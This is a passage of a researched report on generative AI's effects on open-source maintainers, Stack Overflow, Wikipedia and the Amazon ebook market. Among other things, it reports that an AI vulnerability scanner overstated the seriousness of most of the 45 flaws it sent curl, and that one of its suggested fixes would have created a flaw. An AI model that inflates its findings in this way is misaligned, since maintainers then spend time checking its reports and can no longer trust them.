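
Pull requests did not cause curl the same trouble, because about 200 automated jobs test each one and nobody has to look at it until it passes. A security report is mostly prose, so a person must read it and work out whether the flaw is real. How badly easy-to-produce submissions overload a project therefore depends partly on how much of the first check a machine can do.

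### Better reports and more work

The team moved its security reports to GitHub but decided this was a mistake, and Stenberg announced a return to HackerOne from 1 March, still without rewards. The junk reports did not come back, and in April *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) described reports that were better and more numerous. By late May the team was receiving more than one a day, double the rate of 2025 and four to five times that of 2024 (Stenberg, 2026, *The pressure*). In a weekly email that month, Stenberg said that 18 had arrived within 24 hours one Thursday, as many as used to come in two months.

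The end of the bounty may have deterred some junk reports, but AI models were also getting better at finding flaws, and the two changes came too close together to separate their effects. It is clearer that people didn't need the money, since they sent more reports after curl stopped paying for them. Reputation may be part of the reason. Curl credits people who find real flaws, and on Lerner and Tirole's account, public credit from such a well-known project should be worth having.

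Accurate reports brought more work because they require a fix, a test and a public advisory listing the affected versions, whereas false reports only have to be disproved. Stenberg wrote that his wife had voiced concern about his working hours for the first time in his life (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In July 2026 the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports for a month. Stenberg wrote that they felt relieved within days. They took holidays, reviewed features that had been waiting, and went back to neglected parts of the code. "It felt like the good old days again," he wrote, and the break reminded them how much fun open source was. This is one team's account, and the holidays may partly explain why they felt better. But it fits Ryan and Deci's claim about autonomy well, because the maintainers were programming before, during and after July, but during the break they could choose what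 to work on.

The relief didn't last. In October Stenberg wrote that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and "brought to the brink", and on 26 October the project began handling less serious vulnerabilities in public, hoping that more people would help. In November Anthropic's automated scanning service, which curl had asked to join, sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. The maintainers judged that five were real vulnerabilities and 36 were ordinary bugs. Of the other four, three weren't bugs, and one had the problem backwards, so the recommended change would have created the flaw it was meant to fix. The service had therefore found real faults in 41 of the 45 cases, but it exaggerated the seriousness of most of them, and most were faults that no user had ever run into.

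In September the same scanner had also led to the discovery of one of curl's worst flaws in a long time, which under rare conditions could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's computer. People who use curl are safer as a result. Stenberg rejects the common advice to ignore anything AI produced, because ignoring a real vulnerability would betray those users. He and some other maintainers also sell support for curl, and their customers pay for secure releases. He stopped calling the reports slop once they became accurate. He says the many good reports are much harder for the project to handle than the slop was.

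### Pull requests across 294 projects

Afroz and colleagues looked for a similar flood in ordinary contributions. They collected more than 1.2 million pull requests from 294 popular projects between January 2023 and December 2025. They used the weekly pattern of the first two years to project what 2025 would have looked like if that pattern had continued, then compared the projection with what happened. The table shows the differences. Its last column was calculated for this report by multiplying the changes in the other two.

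| | Pull requests sent | Share merged | Implied number merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All contributors | +6.8% | −1.1% | +5.7% |
| Repeat contributors | +6.9% | −3.5% | +3.2% |
| One-time contributors | +5.8% | −18.2% | −13.4% |

A one-time contributor is someone who sent a project exactly one pull request or fault report. Maintainers merged about 40% of these people's pull requests, compared with an expected rate of about half. One-time contributors sent more, but maintainers accepted fewer of their changes. Overall, the projects accepted more changes than expected, so there is no sign here that less software is being made.

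Repeat contributors sent about 497 of the roughly 520 additional pull requests per week. This doesn't fit the popular view that the increase comes mostly from strangers who contribute once and don't return, although someone who sends the same project five careless pull requests also counts as a repeat contributor.

The exact sizes are uncertain. The reported share merged fell by 1.1% overall, which is less than it fell for either group. That could only happen if repeat contributors, whose work is more often accepted, had come to make up a noticeably larger part of the total, and they hadn't. The figures for the two groups imply an overall fall of about 4%. Afroz and colleagues made a separate projection for each row, and the errors evidently don't cancel. With a 4% fall, the number of merged changes would still have risen by about 3%.

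The estimate may also depend heavily on one project. Kibana, a tool for displaying data, went from 364 pull requests a week in 2024 to 545 in 2025, an increase about a third as large as the estimated excess for the entire sample. Afroz and colleagues removed accounts whose names marked them as bots, but an automated account with an ordinary name would have remained in the sample.

The larger weakness is that the study has no comparison group and doesn't observe who used AI, so anything else that changed in open source in 2025 would also affect its estimates. Afroz and colleagues checked for false effects by testing as if the change had come in January 2024. They found none on pull requests, which is reassuring, but they did find one on fault reports. This makes their estimate that people filed 8% fewer fault reports in 2025 much less reliable.

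### What maintainers call slop

Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, relied on maintainers' judgments instead of guessing who had used AI. They searched 10,000 popular, established projects for pull requests with a title or label such as "slop" or "ai spam", and found 1,786 after removing false matches. The earliest dated from July 2024. The monthly number rose from 13 in September 2025 to 62 in January 2026 and 342 in May, then levelled off.

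These pull requests look ordinary at first glance, and reviewers can't catch them by size. The typical one changed two files and about 37 lines, and two thirds were linked to a fault or request that somebody had already reported. Only 14% of the senders disclosed at the outset that they had used AI. Maintainers closed half of the rejected ones within about six hours, and most of the rejections without a stated reason came from the two projects with the most slop. Raskin and colleagues think the lack of explanation is consistent with fatigue, though they allow that it might be a policy of not arguing with senders.

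Maintainers merged fewer than 1% of the flagged pull requests, compared with about 85% of pull requests in a large study from before AI coding tools. This contrast is less striking than it sounds, because maintainers use the word "slop" for work they have decided to reject. The number of affected projects is more informative. Only 76 of the 10,000 projects had any flagged pull requests, and two of those, Hugging Face's Transformers library and the Python library Click, accounted for about 42% of the total. Many maintainers close bad submissions without labelling them, so the true figures must be higher. Part of the rise in flagged pull requests may also reflect the growing popularity of the word "slop".

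The Linux Foundation's survey suggests a much wider problem. Its 234 respondents, who included contributors as well as maintainers, estimated that about one in four pull requests was low quality or AI-generated. On projects with more than 50 contributors, the estimate was close to one in three, and maintainers there named burnout as their main worry, ahead of code quality. The category includes careful patches written with AI as well as careless ones, and people with many pull requests to review may have been more likely to respond. But even a generous allowance for this leaves a large gap between one in four and the few hundred a month that maintainers flagged in 10,000 projects. Most of that gap is probably work that maintainers dealt with without flagging it.

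### How projects responded

GitHub built much of its popularity on pull requests, but in February 2026 it let projects turn them off, and in June it let projects limit how many an outsider can have open at once. Geerling (2026) manages more than 300 projects and has seen more AI slop in them. In *AI is destroying Open Source, and it's not even good yet*, he expects more and more projects to turn off pull requests.

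ESLint, a widely used tool that checks JavaScript code for mistakes, ended its programme of paying contributors. In *ESLint Ends Paid Contributor Program as AI Upends Open Source Collaboration*, Gooding (2026) describes the decision as part of a wider tightening of rules at projects including the Rust programming language and the Godot game engine. curl had already stopped paying for reports. Both schemes let outsiders earn money from open source, but such rewards become harder to run when people can produce the work with very little effort.

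Many other projects have written rules on AI-generated contributions. Yang and colleagues sorted 67 of these projects into three approaches. Some refuse AI-generated work, others accept it if the sender discloses the AI and takes responsibility, and the rest apply their usual quality standards. In the Linux Foundation's survey, about a third of projects had a formal policy that allowed AI-assisted work and one in ten banned it. The others had no written policy or were still deciding.

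Afroz and colleagues asked 229 people in open source which defences they would be likely to adopt. The most popular were stricter automated tests (73%) and closing suspicious submissions without review (71%), both of which take little effort. Only 34% were likely to spread the work by rotating it or asking the community to help, which needs volunteers with time to spare. Most (67%) liked the idea of making contributors show that they understood their own change. That would separate a careful beginner from somebody pasting in a machine's output, but a maintainer would have to read the explanation, which an AI agent can also write.

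### The way in for newcomers

The easiest defences are hard on beginners. Transformers bans generative AI in first contributions, and its automated checks treat a new GitHub account as suspicious. Both measures are understandable in the project with the most flagged pull requests. But a programmer who has just joined GitHub and sends her first small fix has the same profile as the senders the project wants to stop.

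Projects have traditionally set aside easy tasks, often labelled "good first issues", so that newcomers can learn on them. These are also the tasks an AI agent finishes most easily. Afroz and colleagues quote mentors who complained that people using AI were quickly taking these tasks, and one who had stopped assigning tasks at all. Another mentor used to enjoy reviewing beginners' pull requests, mistakes included, because each was a real attempt to learn, but now felt that reviewing was "free work for robots to validate their code". Mentors could see from a beginner's mistakes what the beginner had misunderstood and help with it, but a polished patch from a model hides those misunderstandings.

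At EuroPython 2026, fifteen maintainers of scientific Python and Linux projects discussed AI for more than two hours with pyOpenSci, a group that supports scientific software. *When the Human Disappears* (Wasser, 2026) reports that the conversation kept returning to the loss of human contact, though the organisers had expected to hear mostly about reviewing time. Maintainers described the pleasure of helping somebody fix a first bug and watching them improve. Now they often couldn't tell whether there was a person to help. One maintainer had accused a contributor of using AI, then learned that the contributor had written the text himself the night before. Others met people who opened many pull requests on well-known projects to improve a CV or get past an automated hiring filter. People did this before AI, but the maintainers said such pull requests now made up a much larger share of what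 they received.

Fifteen people are a very small group, and those who choose to spend two hours discussing AI at a conference probably have stronger feelings about it than most. Their account is evidence of what the loss feels like, but not of how common it is. Counting pull requests would miss this loss, because a project can receive more contributions than ever and still become less rewarding to run for a maintainer who enjoys teaching beginners.

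Newcomers are still arriving, at least at curl. In January 2026 the project had 1,431 authors, meaning people who had had a change accepted. By the release of version 8.22.0 at the start of September, Stenberg counted 1,518, and 29 of that version's 43 authors were new. The increase since January is equivalent to about 140 new authors a year, compared with an average of about 110 over the four and a half years in which the total went from 1,000 to 1,500. Two thirds of the authors up to January had made only one change, so even before AI most newcomers never made a second. It isn't known yet whether more or fewer of the 2026 newcomers will do so.

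Most maintainers who responded to the Linux Foundation's survey agreed that AI makes it easier for newcomers to get involved, but those who thought new contributors now need more mentoring outnumbered those who thought they need less. If newcomers do need more mentoring, AI brings in more of them while also taking up more of their mentors' time.

### Patches that help

Miguel de Icaza maintains SwiftTerm, a seven-year-old library for building text terminals. In *What Maintaining SwiftTerm Taught Me About AI Contributions*, de Icaza (2026) estimates that about 80% of the pull requests sent to the project involve AI, and he is grateful for most of the contributions he receives. The early AI fixes he saw, mostly in other people's copies of the project, covered up symptoms and weren't worth merging, but over the past year they have become roughly right. Maintainers used to answer complaints with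 "patches welcome", knowing that the person would almost never write one. Now users do send patches, and de Icaza values even the flawed ones because each shows a problem that somebody has met in practice.

De Icaza also has Claude and ChatGPT review a patch before he reads it closely, and he says they find design faults that would take him hours to trace. In the Linux Foundation's survey, three in four maintainers used AI in some similar way. But de Icaza pays for his models and is expert enough to tell when a review is wrong. He concedes that his approach is harder to follow on a project the size of Godot, where a few core maintainers are already overstretched.

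Godot rejected a small fix from him because he had disclosed that AI helped with it. His team has 60 to 80 more improvements to Godot, and it is simpler to keep them in a private copy than to argue about the rules. He argues that a ban based on how people wrote the code punishes those who are honest about it. Contributors disclosed AI use in few of the flagged pull requests, which suggests that many have already reached the same conclusion, although some may never have thought about disclosing it.

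Studies of coding assistants mostly point to more contributions, but also to problems with coordination or quality. Raskin and colleagues cite work by Song, Agarwal and Wen on GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as a programmer types, as evidence that such tools let new contributors take part but can make shared projects slower to coordinate. Afroz and colleagues cite a study of the AI code editor Cursor which found that open-source projects sped up in the short term but ended up with more complex code. Neither result supports the fear that programmers contribute less once a machine can write the code, but they suggest that some of the effort AI saves the author later becomes work for whoever maintains the code. Zorz (2026), in *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, cites six authors writing for a computing society who say that figures for open source as a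 whole are hard to collect because it has no central management.

### Tired maintainers and maintainers who leave

There is plenty of evidence that maintainers are tired, but little that they quit. Stenberg has described the fatigue for two years, the survey found burnout at the top of the list on large projects, and the mentors and the EuroPython group reported the same. Wasser mentions, without giving a number, that some people who refuse to use AI tools have left the technology industry because of the strain. Afroz and colleagues quote a message saying that several groups within the Python organisation were taking a year off because of burnout. The message was posted to a mailing list for mentors, so the groups may have been pausing their mentoring rather than their programming, which would hurt beginners first.

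curl's maintainers took a month off from reports and came back. The version they were working on at the time still contained 525 changes to the code, or about 7.5 a day, compared with roughly 10 a day over the previous year. That is a modest dip for a summer in which people took holidays. Like the volunteers in Omidmand and Nosratabadi's data, whose motives predicted their intentions better than their effort, these maintainers have kept working through a marked change in how they feel. Duty to users and contracts with customers seem to be holding them there, and neither depends on the work being fun.

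None of these studies measured how many maintainers left. Researchers could start with the 76 projects that had flagged pull requests, check how many of their maintainers were still reviewing changes a year later, and compare them with similar projects that had no flagged pull requests. They would need to look at individuals as well as averages, because a survey of thousands of projects could find that hardly any maintainers had left and still miss how much depended on the few who had. At curl, for example, Stenberg had made 20,000 of the 37,604 recorded changes by January 2026, and the contributor with the second most changes had not been active since 2013.

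## Stack Overflow and Wikipedia

Programmers have asked one another for help on Stack Overflow since 2008, and the site holds about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. In September 2026 people posted about 1,000 new questions, less than 1% of the number posted in the month ChatGPT came out. Neither Tailwind nor curl lost nearly as much. But people usually ask a question because they are stuck, not to give something to the public, so the fall may only mean that they now get help elsewhere.

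### What people get for answering

On Stack Overflow, anyone can answer a question. Other users vote questions and answers up or down, and the person who asked can mark one answer as accepted. Upvotes move a post up the page and add to its author's reputation, a public score that unlocks privileges such as commenting and editing. In the upvote experiment by Wachs and colleagues, the typical user had a reputation of 15, so one upvote, worth 10 points, raised it by two thirds.

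Somebody who answers often therefore gets points, thanks, practice on unfamiliar problems, and a record that employers can see. She may also see people using her answers years later. In self-determination theory, the votes support her sense of competence, and the thanks support her sense that she matters to someone. Nearly all of these rewards depend on other people asking questions.

### The first six months after ChatGPT

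Activity on Stack Overflow had been shrinking since 2016, from about 110,000 questions and answers a week to about 60,000 in 2022. To separate ChatGPT's effect from this decline, del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared the site with four others that they expected ChatGPT to affect less. Two were the Russian version of Stack Overflow and a Chinese programming site, Segmentfault, because OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in Russia or China. The other two were mathematics sites, because the free version of ChatGPT was then poor at mathematics. Their model is

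$$\log(\text{posts}_{p,t}) = \alpha_p + \lambda_t + \beta\,T_{p,t} + \varepsilon_{p,t}$$

where $p$ is the site and $t$ the week. The term $\alpha_p$ captures each site's usual level of activity, $\lambda_t$ captures anything that affected all the sites in a given week, such as a holiday, and $\varepsilon_{p,t}$ is what remains unexplained. $T$ equals 1 for Stack Overflow after ChatGPT's release and 0 otherwise, so $\beta$ measures how far Stack Overflow departed from the other sites. The estimate was −0.163, or 15% fewer posts on average over the six months. The gap widened as more people took up ChatGPT, and settled at about 25% by the end of April 2023.

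The true effect was probably larger, because some people in Russia and China got around the restrictions and the comparison sites may have lost posts to ChatGPT as well. The result also holds without the Russian and Chinese sites. The comparison can't be extended to later years because chatbots have since become available in both countries and good at mathematics, which leaves no unaffected site.

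### Down to a thousand questions a month

The decline then got steeper. According to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026), users asked 1.34 million questions in 2022, 789,000 in 2023, 399,000 in 2024 and 109,000 in 2025. The annual falls were 41%, 49% and 73%. KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) gives 969 questions for September 2026, compared with about 207,000 in March 2014, the site's busiest month. Monthly counts can differ by several hundred depending on when somebody runs the query, but that is small compared with the fall since 2014.

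AI was not the only cause of Stack Overflow's decline. The monthly number of questions had almost halved between 2014 and ChatGPT's release, and many programmers blame moderators who closed questions quickly and were unfriendly to beginners. In a sample of 968 posts by new users cited by PPC Land, 49% were closed, got no response or received an unexplained negative score. Still, the site had lost 99% of its questions by September 2026. If weekly posts had kept falling at their earlier rate of about 7,000 a year, it would have lost a little under half of its 2022 activity by then.

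### Lost need or lost motivation

Easy questions disappeared first, as we would expect if people merely stopped needing help with problems a chatbot can solve. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to sort 54,600 questions, mostly about the programming language Python, by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The drop in easy questions was concentrated in popular topics, where models had the most text to learn from. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a similar pattern in the first seven months after ChatGPT's release, when questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% and questions on novel ones reached 41% of the total.

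However, these are shares of a shrinking total. If Han and colleagues' percentages hold for the whole site, the number of advanced questions fell by nearly 90%, from about 16,000 a month in late 2022 to about 2,000 in late 2025, and the number of easy questions fell even faster. Perhaps AI now answers most of the advanced questions, or perhaps programmers with hard problems no longer expect an expert to be reading. The number of questions would fall in either case, so it can't show which explanation is right.

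Answers are better evidence about motivation than questions, because people who answer come to give help rather than get it. In del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' data, answers seem to have fallen faster than questions. If people answered less only because there were fewer questions, the two should have fallen about equally fast. Questions dropped by 10% relative to the other sites and all posts by 15%, which implies a drop in answers of nearly 20%. The margins of error on these figures are wider than the gap between them, but people with more than ten earlier posts also cut their answers by more than their questions, which is some further evidence of a difference. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brings less visibility when fewer developers use the site. Answers would also fall if questions became harder, even if people were as willing to help as before, because fewer of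 them would know the answer.

In *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026) sorted users by what they had done in the year before ChatGPT. Users who had mostly answered questions wrote fewer answers the following year. Those who had mostly asked questions asked less and answered more, and their answers came to resemble ChatGPT's. Part of this would probably have happened without ChatGPT, because people selected for answering a lot in one year tend to answer less in the next, and people selected for rarely answering tend to answer more.

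Kim and colleagues' findings on accepted answers are harder to explain that way. Askers accepted a larger share of answers from habitual answerers than before, and a smaller share from people who had mostly asked questions. This fits poorly with the argument of Kenny Ching, a researcher at the University of Auckland, that experts are leaving because AI has made their knowledge invisible. Infrastructure News' *Non-expert contributions look increasingly similar* reports that Ching followed 24,304 contributors over 17 months and found that users with high reputations left at an accelerating rate after generative AI became widely available. He calls the cause "signal compression", meaning that an expert's answer no longer looks different from a chatbot's.

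That is one way of losing credit, but we can't tell from the departures alone why people left. An expert who finds fewer questions she can answer might leave without feeling devalued. And if askers could no longer tell expert answers from the rest, the experts' acceptance rate should have fallen, but it rose. Ching could reply that an asker can try an answer to see whether it works, while an employer looking at someone's profile can't. Stack Overflow recently brought back Developer Story, a feature that lets people display verified contributions, so the company evidently thinks its users still want credit.

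Stack Overflow's users are still programming. *Coding Alone?*, a study of GitHub, found that developers' output has become less closely tied to how much they take part in public reviews and comments, so people can keep making software while withdrawing from public discussion of it.

### How askers become answerers

The upvote experiment helps to connect being needed less with being less motivated. Each day a script picked about 80 new questions to upvote and 200 to leave alone, and the askers didn't know about the experiment. Wachs and colleagues recorded the last main results two weeks before ChatGPT's release, so users could assume that any appreciation came from a person.

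An upvote made people slightly more likely to ask again and to answer somebody else. After twelve weeks the effect on asking had vanished, but people who received an upvote were still 6.4% more likely to have answered someone. Much of that lasting effect seems to come from getting help. An upvote raised an unanswered question's chance of getting an answer by about eight percentage points. Wachs and colleagues estimate that these extra answers account for up to two thirds of the effect on answering, but at most a fifth of the effect on asking. An upvote didn't make users more active if their question already had an answer, and neither did getting more views without an answer.

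A weakness of these estimates is that almost a third of the intended sample dropped out, mostly because people deleted their questions, and dropout was higher in the group without upvotes. Wachs and colleagues call their results robust to this. But in their worst-case calculation, the separate effects on asking and answering stay above zero only for users who received a single upvote, not for upvoted users as a whole.

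If the result is right, asking questions is one way newcomers become answerers. Someone who gets help from a stranger becomes a little more likely to help the next person. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets a solution sooner but skips this experience, so a site that loses questions also loses future answerers. Experienced answerers also respond to encouragement. Wachs and colleagues cite a separate experiment by Jiang (2025), in which anonymous upvotes on already active users' answers led those users to write 15% more.

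An upvote changed behaviour by only about two percentage points. Even if every vote had disappeared, effects this small could not explain a 99% fall in questions unless they compounded for years. Questions probably fell mainly because people no longer needed the site, and the loss of encouragement then made it harder for the site to recover.

### Reddit's programming communities

Programmers also talk on Reddit, which has separate communities for particular languages and tools. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared posting from October 2022 to March 2023 with the same months a year earlier. Questions on Stack Overflow fell sharply, and daily visits fell about 12% below the level estimated from other popular websites. The Reddit communities on the same subjects showed no detectable decline.

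Burtch and colleagues attribute the difference to social ties. Stack Overflow's rules favour plain questions and answers, whereas Reddit's communities are more sociable, and a chatbot can't easily replace company. This fits the idea that relatedness keeps people taking part. But they did not measure how close the members of each community were, and the sites differ in other ways. People also go to Reddit for news, opinions and personal experience, which ChatGPT couldn't supply in early 2023, regardless of how attached members felt to one another.

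There is some evidence against the idea that social ties keep people contributing to online communities. Kim and colleagues cite a study which found that expert users became less active in some Reddit communities with many loyal members after ChatGPT's release. It also found that newcomers posted more in communities about factual topics, perhaps because AI helped them write. The mix of contributors can therefore change even when total activity stays steady.

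It is unclear whether beginners left Stack Overflow first, because two studies suggest opposite answers. Burtch and colleagues found that the accounts asking questions were getting older on average, and concluded that newer users were leaving. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found the smallest drop, about 8%, among people posting for the first time, compared with over 20% among those with 1 to 100 earlier posts. The studies measure experience differently, one by account age and the other by number of earlier posts, and somebody can open an account years before posting anything.

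### Wikipedia and the paradox of reuse

Wikipedia had a related problem before chatbots. In 2015 Dario Taraborelli described a "paradox of reuse", in which the more useful a site's content becomes elsewhere, the less reason people have to visit the site. Google, for example, shows facts from Wikipedia in a box beside its search results. The reader gets what she wanted without opening the article, so she never notices mistakes in it that she might have corrected. If enough readers do this, Wikipedia loses potential editors, and eventually Google's box gets worse too. Chatbots do the same for almost any question, often without showing where the answer came from.

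Wikipedia's readership has fallen, but much less than the number of questions on Stack Overflow. PPC Land reports that visits by people fell by 8% over a year, while total visits rose because of automated programs that collect text. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, pays to serve these programs, which supply material to machines that may reduce its readership. The foundation reported that such programs caused 65% of its most expensive traffic and that it sometimes had difficulty serving human readers (cited in Noroozian, Aldana and colleagues, 2025, *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons*).

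Editing seems to have fallen along with readership on some Wikipedia articles. Kim and colleagues cite a study which found that page views and edits both declined more for articles that overlapped heavily with what ChatGPT would write. This is better evidence of lost motivation than the fall in questions on Stack Overflow, because Wikipedia editors don't have to wait for questions, and an incomplete article needs work however few people read it. But readers also find gaps, so fewer readers could mean fewer corrections even if regular editors were as keen as before. The comparison between articles also doesn't establish that editing fell overall, since editors may have moved to subjects that ChatGPT covers badly.

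Wikipedia's regular editors may lose less motivation than Stack Overflow's answerers when readers leave, because much of their recognition comes from one another and can continue for a while without those readers. Wachs and colleagues cite an experiment in which symbolic awards raised the share of editors who stayed by about 20%, and another in which tokens of appreciation from fellow editors raised productivity by 60%. Newcomers can rely less on such rewards. Kim and colleagues describe an interview study in which experienced editors used AI to take on new subjects, while newcomers had AI-assisted edits rejected for breaking the guidelines.

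The clearest sign of people withdrawing their work comes from photography. Wachs and colleagues cite Peukert and others (2024), who found that photographers on Unsplash, a site for sharing pictures for free, uploaded less and left at higher rates after the site included their pictures in a dataset for training AI. Photographers don't use Unsplash to get answers that a chatbot could give them, as programmers use Stack Overflow, so the change seems to have been in their willingness to share. They may have objected to the use of their pictures or expected AI images to compete with them.

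### Whether AI still needs human answers

AI models learned a good deal of their programming from Stack Overflow. The network of question sites it belongs to supplied about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to The Pile, a widely used collection of training text. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues therefore worry that chatbots are reducing the supply of public text used to train them. A question on Stack Overflow leaves a public answer that other people and future models can learn from, but a conversation with a chatbot stays private. Only the company that runs the chatbot can learn from it, which gives that company an advantage over newer rivals. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues also compare training models on machine-written text to photocopying a photocopy. Noroozian and colleagues call the danger "model collapse", in which models trained on uncontrolled machine-written text become more repetitive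 and less capable.

Companies pay for human-written text. OpenAI made agreements with Stack Overflow and Reddit in 2024, and PPC Land reports that Reddit recently earned $36 million in a quarter from licensing its data. Stack Overflow's management argues that its users' answers still help to train models and make AI assistants more reliable. In a reply to reports of the site's death, quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), management says that developers come to the site to check what AI has told them. In Stack Overflow's 2026 survey, 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions.

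Progress since 2022 suggests that models depend on new questions less than this argument implies, at least in programming. AI became far better at writing code while the supply of new questions dried up. De Icaza and Stenberg both saw the improvement in what strangers sent them. Programming also has an advantage over most kinds of writing because a computer can run the result. A company can have a model write many solutions, discard those that fail their tests and train on the rest, so it doesn't have to train on uncontrolled machine-written text. A model can also read a new library's code and documentation before anybody has asked a question about it.

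This doesn't make human contributions unnecessary. The models that improved so much had fifteen years of old answers to learn from, as well as code and documentation, much of it written by people. Tests are better at detecting whether a program runs than whether its design will cause trouble two years later. KIberblick points out that old Stack Overflow answers came with dates, objections and comments saying that a solution had stopped working in a later version. People learned these things by using the software, and agents may be able to do the same as they take on more of the work. Stack Overflow has launched a trial version of a separate site where AI agents share what they have learned and check one another's solutions.

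## Novels and the Amazon book market

The number of new English-language ebooks on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in the early 2020s to more than 300,000 a month by late 2025. AI-assisted authors mostly self-publish, so they can upload a file without having to persuade an editor. These totals don't show whether the people who used to write every word themselves still do, or what they now get for it.

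### Ten million ebooks

For *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) searched Amazon for new ebooks in each of its 30 categories, month by month from January 2020 to December 2025, and found about ten million. Amazon rounds its larger search totals, so the counts are approximate. According to FlowingData, Amazon says its internal figures show less growth than these counts do, but it won't share them. Other records suggest that a surge did happen. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 39% rise in 2025 in self-published American titles with an ISBN, the standard identifying number for books.

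Reimers and Waldfogel then took a random sample of 331,360 titles, about 160 for each category and month. Amazon doesn't publish sales figures, so they measured a book's use by how many customers had rated it. They checked this measure against estimated sales of older ebooks and found a correlation of nearly 0.4 a month after publication and 0.6 after about seven months. The number of ratings is therefore a reasonable measure of use across thousands of books, but a poor one for any single book.

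Older books have also had longer to collect ratings. Reimers and Waldfogel recorded the number of ratings in February and April 2026, calculated how quickly books of each age gain them, and projected every book's total to six years after its release. The projections for books from late 2025 are the least certain, since those books had been on sale for only a few months.

They ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 titles through a detector made by Pangram Labs to find out which books contained AI text. They counted a book as an AI book if the detector flagged any of the preview, although it classified most previews as entirely human or entirely AI. The last column of this table shows their yearly totals multiplied by the share of books without detected AI.

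| Year | New ebooks | Share with detected AI | New ebooks without detected AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1.29 million | about 0% | 1.29 million |
| 2023 | 1.76 million | 23% | 1.35 million |
| 2024 | 1.84 million | 34% | 1.22 million |
| 2025 | 3.08 million | 53% | 1.45 million |

AI books account for nearly all the growth, and the number of other books has hardly changed. The AI share the detector found is also close to the share expected if AI accounted for all the growth since 2022, which supports the detector's accuracy.

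The categories that grew fastest were mostly nonfiction. Between the busiest month of 2022 and the busiest month of 2025, releases of travel books rose ninefold and self-help fivefold. Romance and mystery roughly tripled, but the category Amazon calls "literature and fiction" grew by only about 30%. That category and romance had some of the lowest shares of AI books, although Reimers and Waldfogel had expected romance to be the genre most open to AI.

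### A lower average and a wider choice

AI-generated books attract fewer readers. On average, they get about 61% fewer ratings than other books from the same category and month, and their star rating is 0.2 lower. As their share of releases grew, the average new book got worse. But readers choose which books they read, so lower average quality doesn't necessarily make them worse off.

For example, suppose ten novels come out in a month and attract 1,000, 400, 200, 100, 50, 20, 10, 10, 5 and 5 readers. AI then adds twenty more novels. One attracts 150 readers, another attracts 80, and the other eighteen attract 5 each.

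| | Before AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novels released | 10 | 30 |
| Average readers per novel | 180 | 71 |
| Readers of the best novel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Readers of the 4th-best | 100 | 150 |
| Readers of the 6th-best | 20 | 80 |

The average has fallen by 60%, but readers still have all the good books they had before. The top three novels are the same, and the fourth-best and sixth-best are better than the previous ones.

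Reimers and Waldfogel found the same pattern on Amazon. The top 200 books in a category each month, ranked by usage, were used no more in categories that grew faster, but the books ranked below them were. AI had added moderately popular books but no extra hits. In the latest version of the paper, they changed "Quality" in the title to "Usage", which describes the measure better. The number of ratings reflects how many people read a novel and is only weak evidence of whether it is great.

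### Why the estimated benefit shrank

In January 2026 Reimers and Waldfogel estimated that AI could eventually raise the consumer surplus from books (the value buyers get beyond what they pay) by a quarter to a half. By May their estimate was about 7% for books released in 2025. The latest version of the paper, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, concludes that AI books raised the surplus "only modestly".

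The versions from January and May use the same formula:

$$\text{surplus} \propto \ln\left[1+\left(\sum_j e^{\delta_j/(1-\sigma)}\right)^{1-\sigma}\right]$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the appeal of book $j$, which Reimers and Waldfogel infer from its ratings, and $\sigma$ measures how closely books replace one another. If every book were equally appealing, doubling the number of books would raise the term after the 1 by about 47% when $\sigma$ is 0.443, the value Reimers and Waldfogel prefer, but by only 19% when $\sigma$ is 0.75, because a new book would then mostly take readers from other books.

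The January analysis used a different comparison. It had no AI detection, so it compared a scenario in which all books came from the process that produced those of 2020 to 2022 with one in which all came from the process of 2023 to 2025. Readers in the second scenario would be 13% worse off with the same number of books, but 24% better off with twice as many and 53% better off with three times as many. This method attributes to AI everything that changed about new books after 2022. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary of the research, gives smaller gains for the same kind of comparison, about 5% for the actual increase in releases and 10% for a tripling.

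By May, Reimers and Waldfogel could identify the AI books. They removed those books from each year's releases and calculated how much value readers would lose. The loss was 0.4% for 2023, 3.3% for 2024 and 7.2% for 2025. Other values of $\sigma$ give between 3.2% and 9.8% for 2025. This is a better estimate of what AI books have contributed so far, although it assumes that the other books would have been the same without AI. If some people used AI for a book they would otherwise have written themselves, the true gain is smaller.

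The benefit may still be growing, since the gap in the number of ratings between AI books and others narrowed between 2023 and 2025. Much of that gap reflects which authors use AI. More than 40% of books by authors who first published in 2023 or later contained AI-generated text, compared with about 10% of those by returning authors, and the most successful returning authors used AI least. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, the AI books received about 35% fewer ratings in 2023 and 29% fewer in 2025.

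### Authors who were already publishing

The finding that matters most for motivation concerns people who were publishing before language models arrived. Reimers and Waldfogel collected every ebook released since 2008 in eight smaller categories, 479,650 in all. Four were fiction: romantasy (romance mixed with fantasy), fantasy, mysteries with women detectives, and alternative history. They grouped authors by the month of their first book and estimated

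$$\ln(n_{tv}) = \omega_t + \mu_{t-v} + \varepsilon_{tv}$$

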